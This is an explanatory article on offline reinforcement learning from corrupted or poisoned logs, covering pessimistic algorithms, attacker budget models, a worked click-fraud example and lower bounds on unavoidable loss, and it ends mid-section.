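# Offline reinforcement learning from corrupted or poisoned data

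## Learning from logged data, and how altered records mislead a cautious learner

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a rule for making decisions from a fixed log of past decisions. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, the algorithm acts, observes the result and adjusts. Such trial and error can be too expensive or too dangerous in medicine or on public roads, but many records of what doctors and drivers did already exist. An offline algorithm has only those records, so it cannot test its conclusions before someone uses them.

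*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) lists logging errors, distribution shift and deliberate manipulation as ways real datasets go wrong. The offline algorithms with the best-understood guarantees are cautious. They use the log to compute a set of plausible environments, then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set. The guarantee holds if the real environment is in the set. Someone who alters records can shift the set until it excludes the real environment, and the algorithm's output may not reveal this.

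### The decision process and the log

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for picking an action in each state. In a hospital, the state might be a patient's condition, the action a treatment, and the reward some measure of recovery. We assume each episode lasts H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1.

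The value function gives the expected sum of the rewards still to come, starting from state s at step h and following π:

V_h^π(s) = E[ r_h + r_{h+1} + … + r_H | s_h = s ]

A companion function, Q_h^π(s, a), fixes the first action too and follows π only afterwards. The Bellman equation links the two:

Q_h^π(s, a) = E[ r_h + V_{h+1}^π(s′) | s_h = s, a_h = a ]

The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Under the best policy, the value of a state is the largest Q-value among its actions. There are no rewards after step H, so an algorithm that knew the rewards and transition probabilities could start at the last step and work backwards to the optimal policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the most direct method for an algorithm that does not know them, which is to count how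 often each next state followed each state and action, treat the frequencies as probabilities, and plan in the resulting model.

Those counts come from the log, which holds N records, also called transitions, each of the form (s, a, r, s′). *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the state–action pairs in a clean log come from some distribution ν, and that the real environment then generates the reward and the next state. An attacker may change some of the records before the learner sees them. The usual measure of the learned policy is its suboptimality, which is the expected return of a comparison policy minus that of the learned policy, both in the real environment.

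How well a learner can do depends on coverage, meaning how well the log represents the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let ν(s, a) be that pair's share of the log. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measure the coverage of π by the largest value of d^π(s, a)/ν(s, a) over all pairs. For a policy that always takes one action in a problem with one state, the ratio is 2 if that action fills half the log and 100 if it fills one percent. Poor coverage of other policies does not affect this number, which is useful because few real logs contain every action in every state.

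With millions of states most pairs never occur in the log at all, and the ratio becomes useless. Much of the theory then assumes a linear MDP. Each pair has a known feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries, and both parts of the environment are linear in it:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ μ(s′) and E[r | s, a] = φ(s, a)ᵀ θ

The learner does not know μ and θ, but records of one situation now carry information about others with similar features. Coverage becomes a matter of directions in the feature space. Let Σ_π be the average of φφᵀ along the path of the comparison policy and Σ_ν the same average under ν. The relative condition number is

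κ = sup over w of (wᵀ Σ_π w) / (wᵀ Σ_ν w)

which is the largest factor by which the comparison policy uses some direction w more than the log does. If every pair has its own separate feature, κ reduces to the ratio of visit frequencies given above.

### Acting on the lower bound

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the obvious rule, choosing the action with the highest average reward in the log, can fail badly even in a bandit, which is an MDP with one state and one step. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the log contains very few tries of those others. One of them is likely to have a single recorded try that happened to give 1, so its average beats 1/2. The researchers prove that for any loss below 0.3 and any log size of at least 500 records, there is a bandit in which this rule's expected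 loss is at least that large, even though the best action makes up more than 90 percent of the data.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the learner's overestimates to a spurious correlation between its choice of action and its estimation errors. The errors average out to zero for any action fixed in advance. But the learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, using the same data that contain the errors, so it favours actions whose errors happen to be large and positive.

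Pessimism is the usual remedy. In a bandit the learner first computes the average reward r̂(a) of each action over its N(a) records. It then puts an interval around the average, wide enough to contain the true mean with high probability. Rashidinejad and colleagues take the half-width, or radius, from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of bounded random numbers strays from its mean:

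b(a) = √( log(2|𝒜|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here |𝒜| is the number of actions and δ is the accepted probability that at least one interval misses the true value it estimates. The learner takes the action with the largest lower bound, r̂(a) − b(a). An action with only one record, even one with a high reward, has a large radius b(a), so its lower bound is low and the learner doesn't choose it.

In general, a confidence set 𝒞 replaces the intervals. It contains every environment (or value function) that the learner still treats as compatible with the log, and the learner chooses the policy π that maximises the smallest value of V^π over 𝒞. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, similarly describe modern offline algorithms as ways of optimising a lower bound on performance. Some subtract a penalty for rarely seen state-action pairs, while others exclude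 rare actions or keep the policy close to the one that produced the data.

Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues analyse, carries the bandit rule through the steps of an MDP. It starts at step H and moves backwards. At each step it estimates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from the log, subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a), clips the result to the range that the remaining rewards allow, picks the best action in each state, and hands the resulting values to the step before. In a linear MDP the estimate is a regularised least-squares fit and the penalty is

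Γ_h(s, a) = β · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

where Λ_h adds up φφᵀ over the records of step h, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and β sets the confidence level. With a separate feature for every pair this is roughly β/√N(s, a), so the penalty shrinks as records accumulate, just as the bandit radius does.

The standard result on clean data bounds the loss by twice the expected penalty along the path of the comparison policy π̃:

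SubOpt(π̂, π̃) ≤ 2 · Σ_h E_π̃[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ]

Jin and colleagues proved this with the optimal policy as the comparison, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to any comparison policy. The learner doesn't need to know the comparison policy. If the log represents some good policy well, the penalties along that policy's path are small and the learned policy is nearly as good. For linear MDPs, Zhang and colleagues use this to show that the loss scales as √(κ/N), multiplied by factors of d and H.

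The bandit case shows where the two comes from. Let L(a) = r̂(a) − b(a) be the lower bound, â the chosen action and ã any other. Then

r(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(ã) ≥ r(ã) − 2b(ã)

The middle inequality follows from the selection rule. The first requires the chosen action's true mean to lie inside its interval, and the last requires the same of the comparison action. The general theorem makes the same kind of assumption, that the true Bellman values lie within Γ of the estimated ones.

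To derive that premise, Jin and colleagues assume compliance, which means that the reward and next state in each record follow the real environment's distribution given the state and action. The data collector may choose actions in any way, even adversarially, but no one may alter the resulting rewards or next states. Li and colleagues similarly note that offline theory guarantees performance only when the rewards in the data are the true ones.

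### A hundred altered clicks

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a form of click fraud in which bots repeatedly call up an ad without clicking, so that it looks unpopular and a competitor gains. Fake clicks make an ad look more popular. Suppose a platform has logged 100,000 displays, with reward 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Ad A has 1,000 records and a true mean of 0.50. Ad B has 50,000 records and a true mean of 0.55. The remaining 49,000 records belong to worse ads. These click rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic readable. Assume also that there is no sampling error, so the averages in the clean log equal the true means.

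With a separate 95 percent Hoeffding interval for each ad, the radius is √(log 40 / 2,000) = 0.043 for A and 0.006 for B. On the clean log, A's lower bound is 0.457 and B's is 0.544, so the learner rightly picks B. Suppose an attacker changes 100 of A's zeros to ones, 0.1 percent of the log. A's average rises to 0.60 and its lower bound to 0.557, so the cautious learner switches to A.

| Log | A: average | A: radius | A: margin | A: lower bound | B: lower bound | Choice |
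|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.043 | none | 0.457 | 0.544 | B |
| 100 of A's records altered | 0.60 | 0.043 | none | 0.557 | 0.544 | A |
| Hundred times larger, same share altered | 0.60 | 0.004 | none | 0.596 | 0.549 | A |
| 100 of A's records altered, with a margin | 0.60 | 0.043 | 0.100 | 0.457 | 0.542 | B |

A's interval now runs from 0.557 to 0.643 and excludes the true mean of 0.50. The first inequality in the chain above therefore fails, because it requires 0.50 to be at least 0.557. Under the clean-data bound, the learner should lose at most twice 0.006, or 0.012 per display, compared with B. It actually loses 0.05. The learner still chooses A if it widens the intervals so that all of them hold at once. With ten ads, the radii grow to 0.055 and 0.008, and A's lower bound still exceeds B's, 0.545 to 0.542.

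Caution made the attack somewhat harder. A learner that takes the higher average would have switched after 51 altered records, whereas the cautious one switches after 87. But the attacker could choose which records to alter, and targeting the scarce action required by far the fewest changes. Turning B's ones into zeros until B fell below the untouched A would have taken 4,344 changes.

A larger log does not remove this bias, and it makes the learner more confident in the wrong estimate. Suppose the platform collects a hundred times as much data and the attacker again alters 0.1 percent of it. A now has 100,000 records, of which 10,000 are false, and its average is still 0.60. The radius has shrunk tenfold to 0.0043, while the bias remains 0.1. The true mean is now about 23 radii from the centre of A's interval, up from 2.3. In general, if the attacker alters a fixed share ε of the log, all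 of it in records of one action with share ν(a), the bias is ε/ν(a) whatever the log size N, while the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The repair is to widen the interval by as much as the attacker could have moved the average. Changing m rewards between 0 and 1 shifts the average of an action with N(a) records by at most m/N(a), so the learner subtracts that too:

L(a) = r̂(a) − b(a) − m/N(a)

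The margin is 100/1,000 = 0.1 for A and 100/50,000 = 0.002 for B. The lower bounds become 0.457 and 0.542, so the learner chooses B again. Both intervals again contain the true values, so the guarantee applies, with a slightly larger bound of 0.016 on the loss relative to B. Lykouris and colleagues use this margin for online bandits, with C/n(a) in place of m/N(a), where C is a valid upper bound on the summed size of all the alterations. Zhang and colleagues discuss the version for MDPs with separate state–action pairs, Hε/ν(s, a). With one step (H = 1), a corruption share of ε = 0.001 and A making up one percent of the log, the margin for A is again 0.1.

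The learner needs a value for m. If it allowed for only 10 altered records, it would still choose A, by 0.547 to 0.544. Allowing for too many can also lead to the wrong choice. If the log were clean and A's true average reward were 0.60, the same margin of 0.1 would make the learner reject the better ad. Lykouris and colleagues note this drawback in the online setting, where the widened intervals cause a loss proportional to C even if nobody has altered anything. The clean and altered cases produce identical logs, so the learner cannot tell from the records alone which margin is right. Zhang and colleagues build an impossibility proof on a two-action example of this kind.

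One altered record can also do more damage in an MDP than in a bandit. In an MDP, the learner fits its estimates to the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. An attacker who replaces the next state can therefore shift that sum by up to the whole value of the remaining steps, which is 19 at the start of a 20-step task with rewards between 0 and 1. This is why H appears in the margin. Once a state has a falsely high value, backward induction also raises the estimated value of every earlier action that leads there, even if the records of those actions are unaltered.

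### Corrupted logs and changed environments

The mathematics of robust MDPs, a neighbouring field, looks almost the same. A robust MDP replaces the single transition law P with an uncertainty set 𝒰, and the goal is to find the policy π that maximises the lowest return R(π, P) over all P in 𝒰. Grand-Clément shows that efficient algorithms exist when the set is rectangular, for instance when the worst case for one state–action pair does not constrain the worst case for another. Chi and colleagues study the distributionally robust version, in which the set surrounds a nominal transition law.

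The purpose is different, though. *DR-SAC* (2025) develops a robust algorithm for continuous control, for cases where the environment in which a policy runs may differ from the one that produced its data. A robot trained on dry floors, for example, may have to walk on wet ones. The nominal model describes the dry floor reasonably well, and the uncertainty set expresses how far conditions might drift from it. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) explains that distributionally robust learning assumes clean training data and a later shift, while corruption-robust learning assumes bad training data and seeks the best policy for a hidden environment that has not changed. The phrase "distribution shift" can blur this distinction. A learner has a corruption problem if some of the log came from a different environment and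 a robust MDP problem if the environment changes after training, and it may have both.

A policy trained to be robust to changes in the environment may also cope with altered records if its uncertainty set is large enough in the right places. But drift in the environment gives no particular reason to distrust scarce actions more than common ones, and a typical set allows the same deviation everywhere. *DR-SAC*, for example, puts a ball of one fixed size around the transition law of each state–action pair. In the click example, a comparable allowance for drifting rewards would lower both ads' bounds by, say, 0.1, to 0.457 for A and 0.444 for B, and the learner would still choose A. The corruption margin restored the right choice because it subtracted 0.1 from A's bound and only 0.002 from B's.

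## What an attacker is assumed to be able to change

The margin that restored the right choice of ad covered 100 altered records, each changed by at most 1. Every guarantee against corruption needs some such limit, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can make any policy look best. Some researchers limit the number of altered records, while others limit the number of altered episodes or the total size of the changes. They also make different assumptions about whether the attacker sees the clean data first and whether the tampering happens before or after the log is complete.

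### A share of the log

The oldest model comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. Each data point comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the sample follows the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

The attacker may choose any distribution Q for the false records. Diakonikolas and Kane explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) that this attacker can only add false records, and does so without seeing the true ones. The number of false records is random, and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that the model limits only its expected value, εN. With ε = 0.001 and N = 100,000, the attacker adds 100 false records on average, give or take about 20.

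Diakonikolas and Kane mostly study a stronger attacker, who inspects the clean sample, removes up to εN points and puts arbitrary ones in their place. Zhang and colleagues carry this over to offline reinforcement learning. Their attacker reads the clean log and replaces any εN records with arbitrary tuples (s, a, r, s′), which may contain invented states, actions that nobody took and rewards of any size. (They also attach Huber's name to the general idea of an arbitrarily corrupted fraction, so the name alone does not settle which model a paper uses.)

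The click example shows how much being able to remove records helps an attacker. An attacker limited to Huber's mixture with ε = 0.001 can add about 100 fake clicks on ad A, but nearly all of A's 500 genuine non-clicks stay in the log. A's average rises only to 0.545 and its lower bound to 0.505, so the cautious learner keeps B. To make the learner switch to A, the attacker must add about 200 clicks, compared with changing 87 records if it can turn non-clicks into clicks.

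Seeing the log matters less here. Suppose the attacker cannot see it but may replace P with any distribution within total variation distance ε, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than ε. An attacker who knows only that A is rare can turn each of A's non-clicks into a click with probability 0.2. This changes the distribution by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001 and raises A's mean to 0.60, as before.

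Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that when samples are independent, any algorithm that works against an attacker who commits to a corruption in advance can be made to work against the corresponding attacker who sees the data. The algorithm is run on a random subset of a much larger sample. To end up with n usable points, their theorem requires a sample that grows as n⁴, so a fixed dataset of a million records would leave about 30, before constants and logarithmic factors. Better proofs might lower this requirement, but some tasks do need more data when the attacker can see it. In one of their examples, estimating how many distinct values a uniform distribution can take needs about √m samples if the attacker deletes points blindly and about m if the attacker sees them first, where m is the number of conceivable values.

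An attacker can do much more damage if it can choose where the changes fall. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies Huber's model to the rewards of an agent that adapts while it acts. At each step, with probability ε, the attacker sees the true reward and replaces it with one of its choosing, but it can't choose which steps are corrupted. On the click log, with ε = 0.001, this attacker would change about one of A's 1,000 records and could move A's average by about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues' attacker, with the same ε, can use all 100 changes on A and move the average by 0.1.

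### Records and trajectories

A log of n episodes with H steps each contains nH records, but the limit on how much an attacker can change may apply to whole episodes, also called trajectories, rather than to individual records. Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the clean log and can then corrupt up to a fraction ε of the trajectories in any way.

If an attacker alters one percent of the trajectories, at most one percent of the records change, so a guarantee for a share of records also covers the same share of trajectories. The converse fails because an attacker can spread changes to records across many trajectories. With 20 steps per episode, changing one percent of the records can affect 20 percent of the trajectories. If the attacker changes only first steps, 20 percent of the first-step records could be false.

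That is a problem for algorithms that fit each step separately. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by randomly splitting the log into H parts after the attack and using one part for each step. The attacker cannot predict the split, so each part should contain roughly the same share of false records. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) instead assumes that the share ε also holds within each step.

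Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose the unit for counting changes according to when the attack happens. They count trajectories if the attacker interferes during collection, since one change can affect everything that follows, and single records if the attacker edits a finished log. In both cases, the attacker can add, delete or alter up to r of these units. This link between unit and timing is only a convention, since Tran and colleagues count trajectories even though their attacker acts after the clean log has been collected.

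### Corruption during collection

Suppose someone shoves a walking robot at step 3 of a 20-step episode. The record of step 3 links the robot's action to a state that the action would not have produced on its own. The robot continues from that state, so its 17 later records differ from those of an undisturbed run, but they still correctly show how the environment responds to its actions.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who sees the current state and the collector's action, then corrupts the reward and the next state before the collector sees them. Ye and colleagues argue that counting altered records is hard here because a difference at one step may come from tampering at an earlier one, so they measure the distortion of the Bellman equation instead.

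The Bellman operator 𝒯_h returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with any function g in place of the next step's value. Let 𝒯_{i,h} be the same operator under the corrupted rewards and transitions of trajectory i. The cumulative corruption ζ bounds the summed gap between the two at the recorded states and actions:

Σ_h Σ_i | (𝒯_h g_{h+1} − 𝒯_{i,h} g_{h+1})(s_{i,h}, a_{i,h}) | ≤ ζ

Ye and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1, and g also lies between 0 and 1, so one record adds at most 1 to the sum. The shove adds to the sum at step 3 but not afterwards. Small distortions add little, and zero-mean random noise in the rewards adds nothing, even if it affects every record.

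When a finished log stores complete trajectories, editing one state can falsify two records. The state at step 4 is also the next state of step 3, so changing it gives step 3 the wrong outcome and makes the action at step 4 appear to start from a state in which nobody took it. Zhang and colleagues' log stores separate tuples, so an attacker can falsify one record and leave all others intact.

In their 2024 paper on learning transition models, Ye and colleagues also place the attack during collection, but they assume that the rewards are known and clean. The attacker replaces the true transition law P with P_i in trajectory i, and the distortion at step h is

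c_{i,h} = sup over s′ of | P_i(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) − 1 |

evaluated at the recorded state and action. The budget C limits the sum of these distortions over all trajectories, separately for each step. The supremum covers the next states that are possible under P, and P_i must have the same support, so the attacker cannot send the agent anywhere it could not have gone anyway. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome, this attacker can do nothing at all.

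The ratio also gives heavy weight to increases in the probability of rare events. Raising the probability of some next state from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 accounts for 99 units of C, even though it shifts the expected next value by at most 0.099.

### Budgets for altered rewards

Papers that design attacks often let the attacker change only the rewards. If Δ_i is the change to the reward in record i, there are three common ways to measure the attack:

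- the number of records changed, ‖Δ‖₀
- the total change, ‖Δ‖₁ = Σ |Δ_i|
- the largest change to one record, ‖Δ‖_∞ = max |Δ_i|

Suppose the platform logged a rating between 0 and 0.9 for each display instead of a click. Adding 0.1 to all 1,000 of A's ratings would move A's average as much as changing 100 entries by 1 did in the click log. The changes total 100 in both cases, but the attack on the ratings alters ten times as many records, each by a tenth as much. The two attacks have the same effect on a learner that takes plain averages, but a filter for extreme values might catch only the larger changes.

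In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the attacker chooses how to measure changes to the data, then makes the smallest change by that measure that forces the learner to adopt a target policy. For a log of T records, the paper's upper bound on the smallest change needed grows in proportion to T if the attacker minimises the total change, but does not grow with T if the attacker minimises the largest change to any single record. So whether the same attack looks small can depend on the measure.

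Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit both the largest change to any one reward and the total change. They reason that an extreme reward makes a record suspicious, and that too many slightly wrong records make the whole dataset look unreliable. Their formal problem defines one limit, B, as the number of altered records, but their theorem computes B as the largest change. Their attacker does not know which algorithm the learner uses, whereas Ma and colleagues' attacker does. Assuming that the attacker knows little makes a successful attack more convincing but a guarantee of robustness less so.

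Experiments often fix two limits at once. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) alters 30 percent of the records and keeps each changed state within a set distance of the original, measured in standard deviations. The paper calls that distance ε, so its ε is not the share of records corrupted. C also has a second meaning in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), where it limits the number of flipped preference labels.

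| Model | Who moves first | What the attacker can alter | Unit counted | A tiny change to every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | Attacker, before sampling | Adds false records | Probability ε per record | Impossible |
| Share of records | Nature; the attacker sees the clean log | Anything in the chosen records | Records | Unaffordable |
| Share of trajectories | Nature; the attacker sees the clean log | Anything in the chosen trajectories | Trajectories | Unaffordable |
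| Cumulative corruption ζ | Collector, at each step | Reward and next state | Summed Bellman gap | Cheap |
| Transition corruption C | Collector, at each step | Probabilities of possible next states | Summed ratio distortion, per step | Cheap |
| Number of rewards changed | Nature; the attacker sees the log | Rewards | Records | Unaffordable |
| Total reward change | Nature; the attacker sees the log | Rewards | Summed size | Cheap |
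| Largest reward change | Nature; the attacker sees the log | Rewards | Size of one change | Cheap |

### Converting between budgets

To compare their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues set ε = ζ/(nH). This conversion is safe when going from ε to ζ. If an attacker alters the rewards and next states in a share ε of the nH records, and each altered record adds at most 1 to the Bellman gap, then ζ is at most εnH, so a guarantee stated in terms of ζ covers this attacker when ζ is set to εnH. If single rewards can reach 1, as in the earlier examples, they must first be divided by H to match the scale.

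Dividing ζ by nH does not reliably give the share of altered records. If someone shifts every reward by 0.001, ζ is 0.001nH and the formula gives 0.1 percent, although every record has been altered. An algorithm with a guarantee for 0.1 percent altered records has no guarantee on this log. The formula can also be wrong when the attacker alters few records. In a lower-bound construction by Ye and colleagues, rewards are either 0 or 1/H and the attacker changes some of the positive ones to 0. Each change adds only 1/H to ζ, so the formula understates the share of altered records by a factor of H.

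Timing causes another mismatch. If someone shoves the robot at one step in each of one percent of its 20-step episodes, ζ is at most 0.01n and the formula gives at most 0.05 percent. Yet one percent of the trajectories differ from what they would have been without the shove, and a guarantee based on whole trajectories has to allow for that one percent.

When the attacker changes only transitions, a budget C limits ζ. A distortion of c shifts the expected value of any g between 0 and 1 by at most c/2, and summing over trajectories and steps gives ζ ≤ HC/2. A bound on ζ does not limit C, because C can be enormous when the attacker makes a rare outcome common.

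### Targeted attackers

Worst-case guarantees hold for every alteration of a permitted kind within the budget. Zhang and colleagues model the attacker as a function that takes the real environment and the clean log and returns any permitted corrupted log. These guarantees therefore cover targeted manipulation, such as making the learner adopt a particular policy or fail one group of patients, as well as errors scattered at random.

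Critics can object that such a guarantee is too weak because real attackers exceed the budget, because the loss it permits is too large to be useful, or because it measures harm by expected return. For example, if a rare condition appears in one of every 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, and an attacker makes the policy lose all its reward in those episodes, the expected return falls by at most 0.02 out of a possible 20.

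## Limits that no learning algorithm can beat

Some loss is unavoidable even when the attacker stays within the budget and the learner knows that budget exactly. Researchers prove such limits by constructing two environments with different best policies and an attack that makes their logs look the same. Any algorithm that has only the log, however much computing power it uses, must treat both environments alike, so it does badly in at least one of them.

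### The rarest state–action pair

Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who may replace a share ε of the records can force a loss of order dHε in a linear MDP with d features and H steps. The argument already works in a task with one state, one step and A actions, provided Aε is at most 1. The actions' shares of the log add up to one, so some action a′ has a share of at most 1/A. Let a* be any other action, and consider two environments:

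- In the first, a* pays 1 with probability Aε/2 and every other action pays 0.
- In the second, a* pays as before, but a′ pays 1 with probability Aε, which makes it twice as good as a*.

Suppose the attacker changes every reward of 1 recorded for a′ to 0. The first environment has no such records, so its log doesn't change. In the second, a′ has at most about N/A records and a fraction Aε of them are ones, so the attacker changes about εN records, which is the whole budget. Every reward recorded for a′ is then 0 in both logs.

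Let q be the probability that the learner picks a′ after seeing such a log. It could have had a* in the first environment and a′ in the second, so

loss in the first ≥ q · Aε/2 and loss in the second ≥ (1 − q) · Aε/2

The two losses add up to at least Aε/2, so one of them is at least Aε/4. The log may by chance contain more ones for a′ than the attacker is allowed to change, so the proof guarantees only that the attack fits the budget with probability at least 1/4.

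To bring in the number of steps, Zhang and colleagues arrange S states in a tree. The agent can reach any state in about half the episode at most, and can then repeat an action that keeps it there, collecting the same reward at every remaining step. There are now SA state–action pairs, the rarest holds at most 1/(SA) of the log, and a loss of order SAε recurs over about H/2 steps. If each pair has its own feature, d equals SA and the total is of order dHε. (The published proof attacks the rarest pair of all, which could be one that only leads further down the tree and pays once. Choosing the rarest pair that the agent can repeat fixes this and changes only the constant, since at least half of the pairs are repeatable.)

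If a log of one million records covers 10,000 pairs, at least one pair has no more than 100 records. An attacker who can alter 0.01 percent of the log, or 100 records, can therefore rewrite that pair entirely. Here SAε equals 1. In the second environment, the rare pair gives a reward every time and the next best pair does so half the time, but the log shows no rewards for the rare pair. As with the ads, a larger log would not help if the attacker controls the same share of it.

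A log that covers all state-action pairs equally is the best case for the learner. If the rarest pair has only three records, changing those three corrupts all the data on it. Zhang and colleagues' bound holds even if the learner chooses how often each pair appears in the log, as long as it chooses before it knows anything about the environment.

The attack changes only rewards, so protecting the recorded states and actions doesn't stop it. As in the click example, the attacker doesn't have to see the sampled log. The attacker must know which state-action pair the collector rarely tries, but not which of the two environments is real, because there is nothing to change in the first one.

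The one-step bound can also be written in terms of coverage. The best policy in the second environment always takes a′. If the log is evenly spread, this policy's relative condition number κ is A, so the unavoidable loss is of order κε.

### Why the loss grows with dimension

The factor d surprised people who knew robust statistics, because some estimators of the mean have an error that does not grow with d when an attacker replaces a share ε of a sample of d-dimensional vectors, under standard assumptions on the clean data. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference as a multi-task effect. In a tabular MDP, a learner has to estimate a different mean for each of the SA state-action pairs, and each record helps with only one of them.

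Mean estimation resembles a survey in which a million respondents each answer all 10,000 questions. If an attacker forges 100 questionnaires, 0.01 percent of the answers to any question are false. A log of separate state–action pairs resembles a survey of the same size in which each respondent answers only one question. Each question then has about 100 answers, so an attacker who forges 100 questionnaires can forge all the answers to one question.

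When pairs share features, the limit depends on the number of features, d, rather than the number of pairs. If every feature vector φ has length at most 1, the eigenvalues of Σ_ν, the average of φφᵀ over the log, sum to at most 1. The smallest is therefore at most 1/d, so some direction of the feature space receives at most 1/d of the log's weight. Suppose the 10,000 pairs above fall into 50 equally common groups with one feature each. Each group then has 20,000 records, so changing 100 of them can move its average reward by at most 0.005.

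The guarantee is empty once the number of features, d, reaches 1/ε, where ε is the share of corrupted records. With 1 percent corruption, this happens at 100 features. Tran and colleagues point out that modern feature representations often have more dimensions than the log has records. In that case, a single altered record makes up more than 1/d of the log, which is enough to make the guarantee empty.

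Tran and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming sparsity, meaning that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. If the log represents one good policy well and there is enough data, they obtain a loss of order H³√(κsε), where Zhang and colleagues' method has d in place of s. This result needs a regression routine that is too slow in general. With a fast routine, √ε becomes ε^(1/4), so a corruption share of 0.01 percent enters the bound as 0.1 instead of 0.01. Even then, one step of the algorithm requires solving an optimisation problem that they do not know how to solve efficiently.

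The lower bound still holds under sparsity, because the one-step example is sparse. If each action has its own feature, only the features of a* and a′ carry a reward, and the attack still works. In that example κ equals A, which is also the number of features, so the bound still depends on the dimension through κ. Sparsity helps when each record carries information about many features, as in the first survey. Tran and colleagues give the example of features that are each +1 or −1 at random, for which coverage does not get worse as d grows.

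Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the factor d is also unavoidable in easier tasks, such as estimating the value of a given policy or imitating the behaviour in the log. The guarantee for their algorithm on logs without full coverage scales with √ε, so it does not match the lower bound when ε is small.

### The same limit under other budgets

When the budget is a total amount of distortion, the proof stays nearly the same. In their 2023 paper, Ye and colleagues measure how well a log covers a class ℱ of candidate value functions by a constant C(ℱ, μ), where μ is the distribution of the log. For any two candidates f and f′, it satisfies

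E_μ[ (f − f′)² ] ≥ C(ℱ, μ) · max (f − f′)²

If two candidates differ anywhere, they must also differ noticeably on the log. In a linear MDP this constant is at most of order 1/d, for the same eigenvalue reason as above. With n episodes and cumulative corruption ζ, no algorithm can avoid a loss of order

ζ / (n · C(ℱ, μ))

which is at least of order dζ/n in a linear MDP. This holds even if the learner knows ζ.

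The factor H is missing only because Ye and colleagues scale an episode's total reward to at most 1. Changing a share ε of all nH records by 1/H each gives a total corruption of ζ = εn, so the bound becomes dε. Rescaling so that each single reward can be as large as 1 multiplies the bound by H, which gives dHε again.

The two budgets differ in practice, though. If ζ stays fixed as the log grows, dζ/n goes to zero and the learner eventually recovers, but it never recovers if a fixed share of the log is corrupted.

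The 2024 paper by Ye and colleagues covers attackers who can only change transition probabilities. In its construction, the agent waits in a starting state until it moves by chance to a second state, where it must choose an action. The best action leads to a rewarding final state with probability 1/2 + η, and every other action leads there with probability 1/2 − η. Whenever the data collector takes the best action, the attacker lowers that action's probability to 1/2 − η. The log then contains no information about which action is best, so the learner can only guess.

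Hiding the best action uses 4η/(1 − 2η) units of the budget C each time the collector takes it. With η = 0.05 that is 0.22 units, or about 222 units if the log contains the action 1,000 times, and a wrong guess lowers the chance of reaching the reward from 0.55 to 0.45. If the log contained the action only 100 times, the same damage would take about 22 units. In general, the unavoidable loss is of order C/(T · Cov), where T is the number of trajectories and Cov measures coverage in the space of transition models. The best upper bound in the paper is larger by a factor of H, and Ye and colleagues do not close that gap.

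All these constructions use bounded rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) gives a lower bound of order √ε for rewards under Huber's mixture model, using two MDPs with one state and one action each, so the bound does not depend on dimension. It relies on rare but very large rewards. A reward of size 1/√ε that occurs with probability of order ε adds about √ε to the mean, and the attacker can make it look like contamination. If rewards were between 0 and 1, contaminating a small share ε of the sample could hide only a difference of order ε. For ε = 0.0001, large rewards thus raise the limit from 0.0001 to about 0.01, ignoring constants. A log with occasional extreme rewards is therefore harder to protect, even if every action in it is common.

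### One log, two explanations

The results so far allow the learner to know what share of the data is corrupted. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, without full coverage, no learner that doesn't know this share can both do well on clean data and stay robust when the data are corrupted. A two-armed bandit is enough to prove this.

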